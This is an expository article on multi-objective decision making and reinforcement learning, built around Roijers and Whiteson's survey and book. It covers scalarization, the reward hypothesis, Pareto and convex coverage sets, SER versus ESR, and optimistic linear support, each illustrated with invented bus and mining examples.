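# Roijers and Whiteson on decisions with several objectives: the 2013 survey, the 2017 book and their use in AI alignment

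## The survey, the book and the case against fixing one reward in advance

Multi-objective decision making is a field of artificial intelligence that studies how a program should act when it has several objectives that conflict. A doctor, for example, wants a treatment that works but also has few side effects. Most research on planning, and on learning from experience, gives the program a single number to maximise, so somebody has to merge the objectives into that number before the program starts. The computer scientists Diederik Roijers and Shimon Whiteson, with several co-authors, have argued since 2013 that this is sometimes too early to merge them, depending on what the designer knows about the wishes of the person the program serves.

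The argument first appeared in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, which Roijers, Peter Vamplew, Whiteson and Richard Dazeley published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2013. Roijers and Whiteson were then at the University of Amsterdam, and Vamplew and Dazeley were at the University of Ballarat in Australia. In 2015 the same four people restated the case in a workshop paper, *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, and complained that researchers were neglecting multi-objective methods. Roijers received a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in May 2016 with the thesis *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*. Max Welling supervised it, and the university lists Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek as assistant supervisors. Whiteson had by then moved to the University of Oxford.

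In June 2016 Whiteson and Roijers gave a conference tutorial, *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, in which Whiteson presented the motivation and concepts and Roijers the methods. Their 111-page book, *Multi-Objective Decision Making*, followed in April 2017. It adopts the survey's approach and shows how to build algorithms on it. Roijers, Vamplew and Dazeley later wrote *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) with fifteen other researchers, not including Whiteson.

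### Decisions with one reward and with several

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function gives the number that the agent (the program that acts) can expect to receive for that step. The model also has a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor. In a bus network, a state might record where the buses are and how many people are waiting at each stop, an action might send a bus somewhere, and the reward might be the negative of the passengers' waiting time, so that less waiting means more reward.

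The total reward over one run is the return. For runs without a fixed end, the usual formula is

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes a step later and 8.1 the step after that.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. It is deterministic if it never randomises, and stationary if it depends only on the current state. Its value is its expected return, the average over all the runs that chance might produce. An MDP with one reward and additive returns of this kind always has a best policy that is both deterministic and stationary, a classical theorem that Roijers and colleagues trace to Ronald Howard's work of 1960. Planners can therefore limit their search to such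 policies. Most standard algorithms also use the fact that returns are sums, computing the value of a state as the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an ordinary Markov decision process only in that each step yields a list of rewards, one for each objective. The value of a policy is therefore also a list, called its value vector. Suppose a bus network planner is choosing among four timetables and knows, for each, the daily cost of passengers' lost working time and the number of pollution credits the operator must buy.

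| Timetable | Lost time (thousand euros) | Credits (thousands) | Total at €1 a credit | Total at €4 | Total at €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 55 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 68 | 2 | 70 | 76 | 84 |
| D | 55 | 8 | 63 | 87 | 119 |

Timetable D is worse than B on both counts, so the planner can discard it without knowing the price of credits. A wastes less of the passengers' time than B but needs more credits, and the two value vectors don't determine which is better. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order. With a single reward, the difficulty does not arise in this form, because the values of two policies from the same starting state are two numbers, and either one is larger or they are equal.

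To rank A against B, the planner needs a scalarization function f, which takes a value vector V and a list of weights w and returns one number, f(V, w). In the right-hand columns of the table, f multiplies the credits by their price and adds the cost of lost time, and the best timetable has the lowest total. (When the costs are written as rewards, both carry a minus sign and the agent maximises the total.) The weights express how much each objective counts, here the price of a credit against a euro of lost time.

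Some researchers avoid the trade-off by turning an objective into a constraint, for example by allowing at most 6,000 credits a day and minimising lost time within that limit. Roijers and colleagues exclude this variant as fundamentally different. Under a constraint, a policy that breaks any limit ranks below every policy that keeps them all, however much better it does on the other objectives.

### The reward hypothesis as a two-step conversion

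Whiteson's "weak argument" for multi-objective methods is that it is easy to think of problems with several objectives. On the tutorial's slides, Whiteson and Roijers describe this argument as necessary but insufficient, because a critic can accept it and still ask why the designer does not simply scalarize first.

A well-known version of the critic's position is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error). It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to Michael Littman as well as Sutton. Later researchers, including Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, have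 tried to work out exactly which goals satisfy it.

Roijers and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that anyone can convert an MOMDP into an ordinary MDP with additive returns. They do not read it as denying that problems with several objectives exist. They break the conversion into two steps. The designer first chooses a scalarization function, then constructs a single-reward problem in which the expected return of every policy, from every state, equals the number that the function assigns to that policy in the original problem. If both steps succeed, multi-objective methods are unnecessary, because any standard algorithm can solve the converted problem.

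This division is useful because the two steps can fail for unrelated reasons. A designer may not know what the user wants, or may know exactly but find that standard algorithms can't handle the converted problem. Roijers and colleagues observe that all researchers working on MOMDPs assume that one step or the other fails for some tasks, but rarely say so. Whiteson states the assumption explicitly in his "strong argument" that scalarizing in advance is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Each of these three cases has its own scenario.

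### Three scenarios in which a step fails

**Unknown weights.** The survey's example is a public transport system that aims to keep both journey times and pollution down. Both objectives can be expressed in money, because economists can price the working time that commuters lose and the operator buys credits for its pollution. But the credits trade on an open market, so their price keeps changing. If the transport system is complex, the operator may be unable to compute a new plan every day.

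Roijers and colleagues propose that the operator compute, in advance, a set of policies that includes a best policy for any price. In the invented example above, the set is A, B and C. Timetable A is cheapest when a credit costs less than €2, B between €2 and €6, and C above €6. On the day, the operator looks up the price and runs the matching timetable. Computing the set takes more work than computing one plan for one price, but the operator does it only once and can do it when computing power is plentiful.

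Scalarization is "impossible" here only in the narrow sense that the weights are unknown at the time of planning. The function is known from the start, and the weights become known before anyone has to act. The example therefore assumes that planning takes too much time or too many resources to repeat whenever the price changes. An operator who could replan overnight would have much less use for the set.

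In the second scenario, **decision support**, the weights are never specified. Economists may be unable to calculate the cost of lost working time accurately, or the user's preferences may be too vague to put into figures. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new train line that would make the network more efficient but block a beautiful view. The designer may not know how to express the loss of beauty as a number. Choosing weights is even harder when the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members want different things. The tutorial gives the example of a patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against the chances of side effects and death.

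The computation is the same as when the weights are unknown, since in both cases the program has to work without them and return a set of policies. Only the final choice is different. People compare what each policy in the set would deliver on each objective and choose one by informal judgement, without a price to determine the choice.

**Known weights.** Here the designer knows both the function and the weights, but the second step of the conversion can still be a problem. If the function is a weighted sum, the designer applies the weights to each reward as it comes in and has an ordinary MDP. If the function is nonlinear, the scalarized rewards of the single steps may not add up to the scalarized value of the whole run. Suppose the city judges a timetable by the worse of its two results. Nobody can then score one bus journey by itself, because its contribution depends on how the rest of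 the run turns out.

Without additive returns, a simple best policy is no longer guaranteed, and the best policy may have to take account of the past or randomise. A designer can try to restore additivity by including the history in the state, but the number of states may then grow enormously. In an invented example, a network with 1,000 states and 500 possible running totals becomes one with 500,000 states. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a method made for MOMDPs may be preferable even though the user's wishes are fully known. Such a method returns one policy, so nobody has to choose from a set.

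Of the three scenarios, this one is the strongest challenge to the reward hypothesis, because the obstacle is mathematical and better information about the user would not remove it. The other two are compatible with the hypothesis. A person who picks a timetable when the price is known, or a treatment after looking at the options, may well be maximising a single quantity that the designer could not write down in advance.

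Whiteson and Roijers also conclude in the tutorial that "the burden of proof rests with the a priori scalarization". The scenarios alone do not support this, because they show only that scalarizing in advance sometimes fails, not how often. A better argument is that a designer who writes down a single reward has already decided how much pollution an hour of delay is worth, while one who keeps the objectives separate has not yet done so. It seems fair to ask the first designer to justify that decision. However, keeping the objectives separate takes more computation, as the survey concedes. And under the tutorial's own classification of problems, multi-objective methods are unnecessary when the designer knows the weights and the function is a weighted sum.

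### Working back from the user's utility

A program that returns several policies needs a criterion for which ones to include. Many researchers start from the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach, because it assumes, as an axiom, that the Pareto front is the right set. Their own utility-based approach starts from the choice that somebody will eventually make. The designer derives the set from what is known about the scalarization function, which kinds of policy the user allows, and whether the user needs one policy or several.

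The two approaches can disagree in the bus example. Add a timetable E that costs €60,000 in lost time and needs 4,000 credits. No other timetable is at least as good on both counts, so E belongs to the Pareto front. Yet B is cheaper than E whenever a credit costs less than €10, and C is cheaper than E whenever a credit costs more than €4, so the operator would not choose E at any credit price. Someone who knows that the operator adds up the cost of delay and credits in euros can leave E out, but someone who knows only that the operator prefers less delay and fewer credits has to keep it. In the second case, the utility-based approach may also lead to the Pareto front, but the choice would be justified by what is known about the operator's preferences.

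All of this rests on the premise that, before anything runs, someone selects a single policy by reducing its value vector to one number, its utility. Roijers and colleagues allow that this step may be "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking, but insist that it still happens. In their 2015 workshop paper, the same four authors state more bluntly that the utility a user derives from a policy is scalar, but that it can be impossible to pose the problem with a single objective at the time when the agent has to learn.

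Roijers and colleagues consider the objection that, if the number exists, the designer could go and find it. In the train line example, one could price the lost view by measuring how far house prices fall in neighbourhoods that used to have it. They accept that scalarization is possible in principle in such cases, but argue that it may be impractical and, more importantly, that it makes people express their preferences in an unnatural way. To fix weights in advance, people have to judge hypothetical trade-offs, such as how many minutes of travel a view is worth. Choosing between two actual plans, with the consequences of each laid out, can be much easier. They cite decision analysis, the applied study of how to help people decide, where analysts usually present the alternatives first and ask for preferences afterwards. The speaker at the University of Oxford's 2017 seminar *Multi-Objective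 Reinforcement Learning* made the same point and added that merging objectives beforehand is error-prone.

The reply is persuasive as a claim about people, but it depends on the set being small enough to look through. It also does not answer the point about house prices, which record what buyers paid and require nobody to imagine anything. A defender of the survey would have to say that such prices measure the wrong thing, for instance because they leave out everyone who enjoyed the view without owning a house there. Somebody would then have to decide how much those people count, which raises the difficulty of choosing weights again.

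The premise looks weakest for groups. Suppose three committee members rank the timetables A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. No set of scores, one per timetable, can reproduce those majorities. The committee will still end up with a timetable, perhaps because of the order in which the chair calls the votes, but it is hard to see how this maximises a hidden utility. So when Roijers and colleagues count committees among the users of decision support, they assume more agreement than a committee may actually have.

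Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, notes that most work in the field still assumes a utility function, although some preferences, even those of a single person, have none. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, in which someone puts safety first and lets comfort decide only between options that are exactly equally safe. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that no real-valued function can represent such a ranking when both quantities vary continuously. The problem doesn't arise for a short list, since anyone who can rank five timetables can also score them from one to five. But a scalarization function has to cover every value vector that might come up, so assuming that one exists restricts the preferences users can have.

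## When a weighted sum is enough and when it fails

Suppose a mining company can send its equipment to one of three sites. In Whiteson and Roijers's tutorial version of this example, the three policies have value vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), with gold first and silver second. Call the policies Gold, Silver and Both.

If an owner sells everything at market prices, the scalarization function is a weighted sum. With weight w on gold and 1 − w on silver, Gold scores 3w, Silver scores 3(1 − w), and Both scores 1 whatever w is. At least one of the weights is ½ or more, so the better of Gold and Silver scores at least 1.5, and no prices make Both the best choice. Likewise, no weights made timetable E the best choice in the bus example.

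Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who still prefers Both, the mixed site, because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. No weighted sum expresses that preference, but the product of the two amounts does, because it gives Gold and Silver a value of 0 each and Both a value of 1.

### Pareto fronts and coverage sets

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Gold dominates a site worth (2, 0), for example. None of Gold, Silver and Both dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A planner can safely discard dominated policies if the scalarization function is strictly increasing, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of the others, always raises utility. (The product is not quite strict, since it scores (2, 0) and (3, 0) equally at 0, but an owner who uses it loses nothing when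 the planner drops the poorer site.)

Roijers and three colleagues regard it as a minimal assumption that getting more of one objective, without getting less of another, never makes the user worse off. They find it difficult to think of an exception that doesn't involve a highly unnatural notion of reward. Three of the four later helped write *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which suggests an exception. To discourage an agent from gathering more of a resource than it needs, it proposes a utility that peaks at a target amount and falls beyond it. For a user with this utility, 3 units of gold may be worse than 2, so Pareto dominance is no longer a safe test.

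A coverage set contains a best policy for every scalarization function the user might have, so its contents depend on which functions are possible. If they are all weighted sums, the planner needs a convex coverage set, here Gold and Silver. If the function could be any increasing one, the planner needs a Pareto coverage set, which has one policy for each value vector on the Pareto front, here all three. The front can contain more policies than this set. If two routes to the gold site are both worth (3, 0), both are on the front, but a coverage set needs only one.

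A planner who knows only that utility is increasing can't rule out any policy on the Pareto front. The survey's example of an increasing function is the Tchebycheff function, which scores a policy mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With (3, 3) as the ideal and equal weights of ½, Both scores about −1 because it falls short by 2 on each metal, while Gold scores about −1.5 because it falls short by 3 on silver. Perny and Weng showed in 2010 that every policy on the Pareto front scores highest on this function for some weights.

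### Why ordinary methods need a weighted sum

Multiplying each objective's total by its weight gives the same answer as weighting every step's rewards and then adding up:

w · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …

Here each r is a list of rewards, and w · r means multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results. The right-hand side is an ordinary return, and the equality still holds when both sides are averaged over many runs. A designer who knows the weights can therefore use any standard algorithm. Most of these algorithms compute the value of a state with the Bellman equation, which relies on returns that add up in this way.

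The product of the totals is not generally equal to the sum of the daily products. If the company digs gold on Monday and silver on Tuesday, it ends up with (3, 3), worth 9 without discounting, but each day's product is 0. An ordinary algorithm that maximised the sum of the daily products would choose the mixed site on both days, leaving the company with (2, 2), worth only 4.

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by the form of the function, the number of policies needed and the kinds of policy allowed. Each combination has its own kind of solution.

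| | Weighted sum | Any increasing function, deterministic policies only | Any increasing function, random choice acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy (known weights) | One deterministic stationary policy | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
| Several policies (unknown weights or decision support) | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed as needed |

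Whiteson and Roijers illustrate the weighted-sum column with someone who collects bottles and cans for money and with a mine that produces gold and silver. They use the choice between radiation and chemotherapy for the middle column, and a student's choice between studying and networking for the last column.

### Alternating and mixing

The non-stationary policies in the table come from an example that D. J. White published in 1982 and that Roijers and colleagues adapt. There is a single state, and at every step the agent takes one of three actions, which pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action is worth

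(1/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ)),

while alternating between the first two, starting with gold, is worth

(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

The silver total is smaller because each silver reward comes one step after the gold. Alternation always yields more gold than the third action, and it also yields more silver when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9, alternation yields about 15.8 gold and 14.2 silver, while the third action yields 10 of each.

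A planner that considered only deterministic stationary policies would keep the (10, 10) policy and never find the better one. The usual way of reading a policy off the computed values fails too, because it picks one best action for each state and there is only one state. To alternate between actions, the agent has to know whether the current step is odd or even. A designer could add that to the state, which would make alternation stationary, but in a larger problem it may be much less obvious what to add.

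If the user accepts random choice, a mixture policy can also do better than (10, 10). It picks Gold with probability p or Silver with probability 1 − p at the start of a run and keeps to that choice. Its value vector is the average of the two policies' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. With a fair coin and γ = 0.9, that is (15, 15). In the original mining problem, where each site gives its reward only once, a fair coin gives (1.5, 1.5), which dominates the (1, 1) of Both.

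This works for any MOMDP of the kind the survey covers. We can plot the policies of the convex coverage set with gold on one axis and silver on the other, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. Mixing two neighbouring policies can reach any point on the line between them, so each policy below the lines is dominated by some mixture. No policy lies above the lines, because for some weights it would beat every policy in the coverage set, which by definition contains a best policy for every choice of weights.

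Roijers and colleagues conclude from this (their Observation 1) that the Pareto front is necessary only when the user needs several policies, the function may be nonlinear and every policy must be deterministic. If the function is a weighted sum, or if the user accepts random choice, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough. (If the weights are known but the function is nonlinear and the policy must be deterministic, the user needs only one policy, which may be non-stationary and lie outside that set.) The researchers call this result surprising, since the Pareto front is the most common solution concept in the field, and know of no earlier work that states it explicitly. The observation is the best argument for the utility-based approach, because a researcher who starts from the Pareto front will often compute far more than the user needs.

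Some users should refuse random choice. Roijers and colleagues mention that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Hayes and colleagues add the example of a dam controller that would, with some probability, open the gates and drain the reservoir onto a town.

### The average run and the single run

Observation 1 also depends on when the user's utility applies. Up to this point the function has taken a policy's average result and turned it into a number. This is the scalarized expected return, or SER. The alternative, the expected scalarized return or ESR, applies the function to the result of every single run and then takes the average:

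SER = f(E[return])

ESR = E[f(return)]

SER and ESR are equal for a weighted sum but can differ widely for the product. Choosing between Gold and Silver with a fair coin gives (1.5, 1.5) on average, so its SER is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, against 1 for Both. But every run ends with (3, 0) or (0, 3), and the product of either is 0, so its ESR is 0 and Both is better, with an ESR of 1. Both is not in the convex coverage set, and no mixture of Gold and Silver gives (1, 1) in a single run, so the argument for Observation 1 holds only under SER.

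Roijers and colleagues raise the distinction in their suggestions for future work. In their example, the randomness comes from the environment. One action leads with equal probability to a state with reward (3, 0) or one with reward (0, 3), and the other always leads to a state with reward (1, 1). Both policies are already deterministic, so requiring deterministic policies doesn't help. The risky action has the higher average reward on both objectives, so it dominates the safe one, and a planner that keeps only the Pareto front discards the safe action, which is the one an ESR user wants.

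White's problem shows how much information the averages leave out. At γ = 0.9, a mixture that picks Gold with a probability of about 0.526 has the same value vector as alternation, and the product gives both an SER of about 224. Alternation gives the same result in every run, so its ESR is also about 224. The mixture produces only gold or only silver for the whole run, so its ESR is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step does almost as well as alternation, with an ESR of about 213.

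According to Roijers and colleagues, SER is appropriate when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR is appropriate when the policy runs only a few times or each run serves a different user. Their main example is a system by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy that learns drug regimes from clinical trial data and trades symptom relief against side effects. A policy could give one patient the most relief with the worst side effects, and the next patient few side effects but little relief. The averages might look excellent, but each patient would probably be unhappy. Even if a clinic runs such a policy thousands of times, one patient's relief does not make up for another's side effects.

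Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about two people who commute every day. The one with a flexible employer can make up for late days by arriving early on others, but the one who is fined for every late arrival cannot.

The survey uses the drug example twice, once to argue against random policies and once to argue for ESR. The second argument seems to identify the problem better, because a deterministic treatment with unpredictable effects can be just as bad for the individual patient. An ESR user also has nothing to gain from a mixture policy, because its expected utility is the average of its components' expected utilities, which can't be higher than the best of them.

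### Work on ESR since the survey

In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no research on MOMDPs that used ESR. In 2018 Roijers, Denis Steckelmacher and Ann Nowé published a learning method for ESR called Expected Utility Policy Gradient. It applies the utility function to the sum of the rewards already received and those still to come.

The best action can depend on the rewards already received. Suppose chance decides whether the mine yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) on the first day, and the company chooses the site for the second. An agent that remembers the first day digs the other metal and always ends with (3, 3), worth 9. Without that memory, its best ESR is 4.5. Under SER, memory makes no difference here, since choosing the second day's site by coin toss also gives an average total of (3, 3).

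Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, turn this into a general conversion. They add the running totals to the state and pay the agent, at each step, the increase in utility that the step brings about:

step reward = f(total so far + r) − f(total so far)

These increases add up to the utility of the final total. In the mining example, digging gold first earns 0, because the product is still 0, and digging silver next earns 9. The result is an ordinary problem with one additive reward, which standard algorithms can handle. So the second step of the conversion behind the reward hypothesis can succeed for a nonlinear function if the user cares about single runs and the designer accepts a larger state. This does not work under SER, because an action's contribution depends on the policy's average result as a whole. Kim and colleagues also present what they describe as the first method for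 learning ESR policies from a fixed dataset, and they allow objectives that are nonlinear both within runs and across them.

The larger state creates two difficulties. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising expected Nash welfare, a product-type utility that rewards balance between objectives, is computationally intractable even in problems small enough to write out as a table. The second difficulty, described in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), is practical. An agent trained with one reward can usually do without the reward signal after training, but an agent that acts on its running totals has to keep measuring them, as the mining company would have to keep weighing its gold and silver.

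*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) applies ESR to agents that must observe ethical limits. Under the utility it uses, good behaviour in some runs cannot make up for a violation in another. The experiments include a control agent that also sees its running totals but maximises a weighted sum. If the ESR agent did better only because it sees these totals, the control would do equally well.

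All these methods require the designer to know the utility function. If it is unknown, the planner needs a set of policies, and Hayes and colleagues reported in their guide that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), Conor Hayes and co-authors proposed a criterion that compares whole distributions of returns. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) also describes the method. For each pair of amounts, one per metal, the planner computes the probability that a run yields at most those amounts. One policy dominates another if this probability is never higher and sometimes lower. The probability of getting at most 1 of each metal is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for Both, so Both does not dominate the coin. The coin does not dominate Both either, because half of its runs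 yield no gold and Both always yields some. The planner therefore keeps the two policies.

In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), Willem Röpke, Roijers and four others built on this idea with the distributional undominated set. It contains the Pareto front and every policy that is best for a "multivariate risk-averse" user who maximises expected utility. Roughly, such a user prefers a shortage of one objective to coincide with plenty of another. A mine owner who multiplies the two amounts instead wants both metals in the same run, so the set may not include the owner's best policy. For example, suppose a policy yields (2, 2) half the time and nothing otherwise. The product gives it an ESR of 2, against 0 for the fair coin, yet the coin dominates it in the comparison of distributions.

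In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, including Roijers and Vamplew, argue that it is a mistake to have to choose between SER and ESR in some problems. A toxic substance can harm workers through one large dose, the total over a month, or the average over years. The first calls for a utility function on each step's reward, the second for ESR and the third for SER, and a responsible employer has to care about all three. In a simulation, three workers of different skill shared three tasks over 30-day schedules. The ESR policy rotated the workers and kept each one's monthly dose near the limit, but it sometimes broke the daily limit. The SER policy protected the two more skilled workers and overexposed the least skilled one. A policy trained on all three timescales at once did both to a greater degree.

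Mertens and colleagues take that last result as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection. It may be due as much to their utility functions, which add up the three workers' scores, so a gain for two of them can outweigh the harm to the third. The experiment shows that the criteria lead to different schedules, but only on one invented problem, with three training runs per method.

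## How the book computes a set of policies to choose from

When a user needs a convex coverage set, Roijers and Whiteson compute it by adapting existing single-reward methods in one of two ways. In the inner loop approach, the designer rewrites the method so that each step handles sets of value vectors. In the outer loop approach, the designer leaves the method almost unchanged and runs it many times with different weights.

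### The inner loop: sets in place of numbers

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an ordinary MDP. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, often 0, and improves the guesses in rounds. For each action in a state, it adds the expected reward to the discounted value of the next state, and keeps the highest result as the state's new value. After enough rounds the values settle, and the best policy is to take the highest-scoring action in each state.

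With several objectives there may be no single highest result, so convex hull value iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008, keeps a set of value vectors for each state. In each round, it discounts every vector in the next state's set and adds the rewards of the action that leads there. It then pools the results for all actions and deletes the vectors that aren't needed to maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. If the next state is random, the algorithm has to combine every vector from one possible state with every vector from the others. In effect, it runs value iteration for all weights at once.

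Whiteson and Roijers illustrate the method with a single state, two actions that give rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a discount factor of 0.5. The first round gives the set {(2, 0), (0, 2)}. In the second round, each action can precede either of these, which gives four candidates, (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). At equal weights all four tie at 1.5, and at any other weights either (3, 0) or (0, 3) scores highest, so the algorithm keeps only those two. Every later round also leaves two vectors, which approach (4, 0) and (0, 4).

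A planner who needs the whole Pareto front can use the same procedure but may delete only dominated vectors. None of the four candidates dominates another, so all four stay. The next round produces eight, and the number keeps doubling, passing a million after 20 rounds. Carrying out one of these policies is also harder, because the right action now depends on which vector the agent is pursuing. In Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé's solution, the agent subtracts each reward from its target, corrects for discounting, and looks up the remainder in the next state's set. *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes the convex coverage set as typically much easier to compute than the Pareto front, as it is in this example.

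Even with the smaller set, convex hull value iteration generates many vectors that it later discards. It identifies them by solving a series of linear programs (optimisation problems in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums), which takes a lot of computation.

### The outer loop: choosing which weights to try

A designer who prefers the outer loop must choose which weights to run. Trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on could miss a policy that is best only between two of those values, and it wastes runs where neighbouring weights give the same policy. Roijers developed a better procedure, optimistic linear support, and presents it as the most important contribution of the thesis. It adapts Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 method for problems in which the agent cannot fully observe the state.

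Suppose a mining company has four possible policies, each with a value in gold and a value in silver: A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (7, 6) and E (8.5, 2). The planner doesn't know this list and has only a solver that, given a weight w on gold and 1 − w on silver, returns a best policy for those weights and its value vector.

| Call | Weight on gold | Best score known before the call | Solver returns | Its score |
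|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | A | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | B | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | C | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4/11 | 6.36 | B or C | 6.36 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 6.67 | A or C | 6.67 |

The first two calls use the extreme weights. Plotted against w, each policy's score is a straight line. A's line is 10w and B's is 10(1 − w), and they cross at w = 0.5, where both score 5. At that weight the solver finds C, which scores 6.5. C's line, 6 + w, crosses B's at w = 4/11 and A's at w = 2/3. The solver finds nothing better than A, B or C at either crossing, so the method stops after five calls and returns all three.

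The planner only has to check the crossings, or corner weights. Between two neighbouring corners, the best known score is a straight line, and so is the score of any undiscovered policy. If an undiscovered policy scores higher somewhere between the corners, it must also score higher at one corner or both.

The word "optimistic" refers to the order of the calls, which starts with the weight where the score could improve most. The first three calls have shown that no policy yields more than 10 of either metal, or more than 13 of both together, because C is best at equal weights. At w = 4/11, the best policy that could still exist would be worth (3, 10) and improve the score by about 1.09. At w = 2/3, it would be worth (10, 3) and improve the score by 1. The planner therefore tries 4/11 first. If there were no time for further calls, it could stop here, and nobody with a weighted sum would lose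 more than about 1.09 by choosing from A, B and C. According to Roijers, earlier outer loop methods gave no such bound on their intermediate results.

E is on the Pareto front, since A has less silver and C has less gold, but the solver never returns it because no weight gives it the highest score. E comes closest to the highest score at w = 2/3, where it scores 6.33 against 6.67 for A and C. A company that sells its metals at market prices therefore loses nothing by not being offered E. A company that cares about averages and accepts random choice also loses nothing, because tossing a coin between A and C gives (8.5, 3) on average.

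Now suppose the company has promised a customer 8 units of gold from every run. It earns nothing if it falls short, and any silver is pure profit if it delivers. If each policy gives the same result every time, E is the best choice. A meets the contract but produces no silver, C breaks the contract, and the coin breaks it half the time. By choosing from the returned set, the company would lose 2 units of silver, and it couldn't tell from that set that E existed.

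The outer loop cannot give a standard solver the user's nonlinear utility function, because such a solver depends on returns that add up. Whiteson and Roijers call the outer loop "very difficult" for nonlinear functions and note that the existing heuristics are not guaranteed to converge or to find a best policy. The inner loop may be the only exact option for a user with such a function, though it works with much larger sets.

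Where a weighted sum is appropriate, the outer loop can use any solver that reports a value vector as well as a score. Solvers usually need only a small change to do this, and any improvement in single-reward planning also benefits the outer loop. If the solver is accurate only to within some margin, so is the resulting set. In Roijers's experiments, optimistic linear support used less memory than comparable inner loop methods and was faster for moderate numbers of objectives. Whiteson and Roijers report that the inner loop is faster for large numbers of objectives.

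### Coordination graphs and applications

Besides MOMDPs, the book applies both approaches to multi-objective coordination graphs, which describe a team of agents that each choose a single action at the same time. The team's payoff is a sum of local payoffs. Each local payoff depends on only a few agents and has one number for each objective. With traffic lights, the delay and pollution on one street might depend only on the lights at its two ends. Twenty lights with three settings each have about 3.5 billion joint settings, so a planner has to use this local structure to avoid checking them all.

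Roijers and Whiteson name three promising application areas: energy, health, and infrastructure and transportation. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, by Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, describes an example from the third area, in which road maintenance planners must balance the cost of the work against how much it hinders traffic.

The applications in the 2016 tutorial give less support to using the convex coverage set. One plans the response to an anthrax outbreak, trading off deaths, false alarms and the cost of investigation. Another controls a semi-autonomous wheelchair, trading off safety, speed and power. Harold Soh and Yiannis Demiris, who worked on both, sought a Pareto coverage set using an evolutionary method, which improves a population of candidate policies by variation and selection.

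### From planning to learning

Unlike a planner, a learner doesn't know the transition and reward functions and has to discover their effects by acting. The inner loop also works for learning if the agent updates sets of estimated vectors from experience. In the outer loop, each call to the solver becomes a complete training run.

In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, including Roijers and Whiteson, chose the outer loop because they saw no clear way to make neural network training work on sets of vectors. Their solver was a deep Q-network, which normally estimates a single return for each available action, modified to estimate one for each objective. They used optimistic linear support to choose the weights.

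Training a new network from scratch for every set of weights is wasteful, because similar weights tend to have similar best policies. Mossalam and colleagues therefore compared three versions: starting from scratch, copying the whole network trained for the nearest weights, and copying all of it except the last layer. The main test was deep sea treasure, in which a submarine on a grid looks for one of ten treasures. More distant treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. When the network's input was an image of the grid, both kinds of copying beat starting from scratch, and copying all but the last layer worked best, averaged over five runs. A complete copy can get stuck in the policy that suited the old weights.

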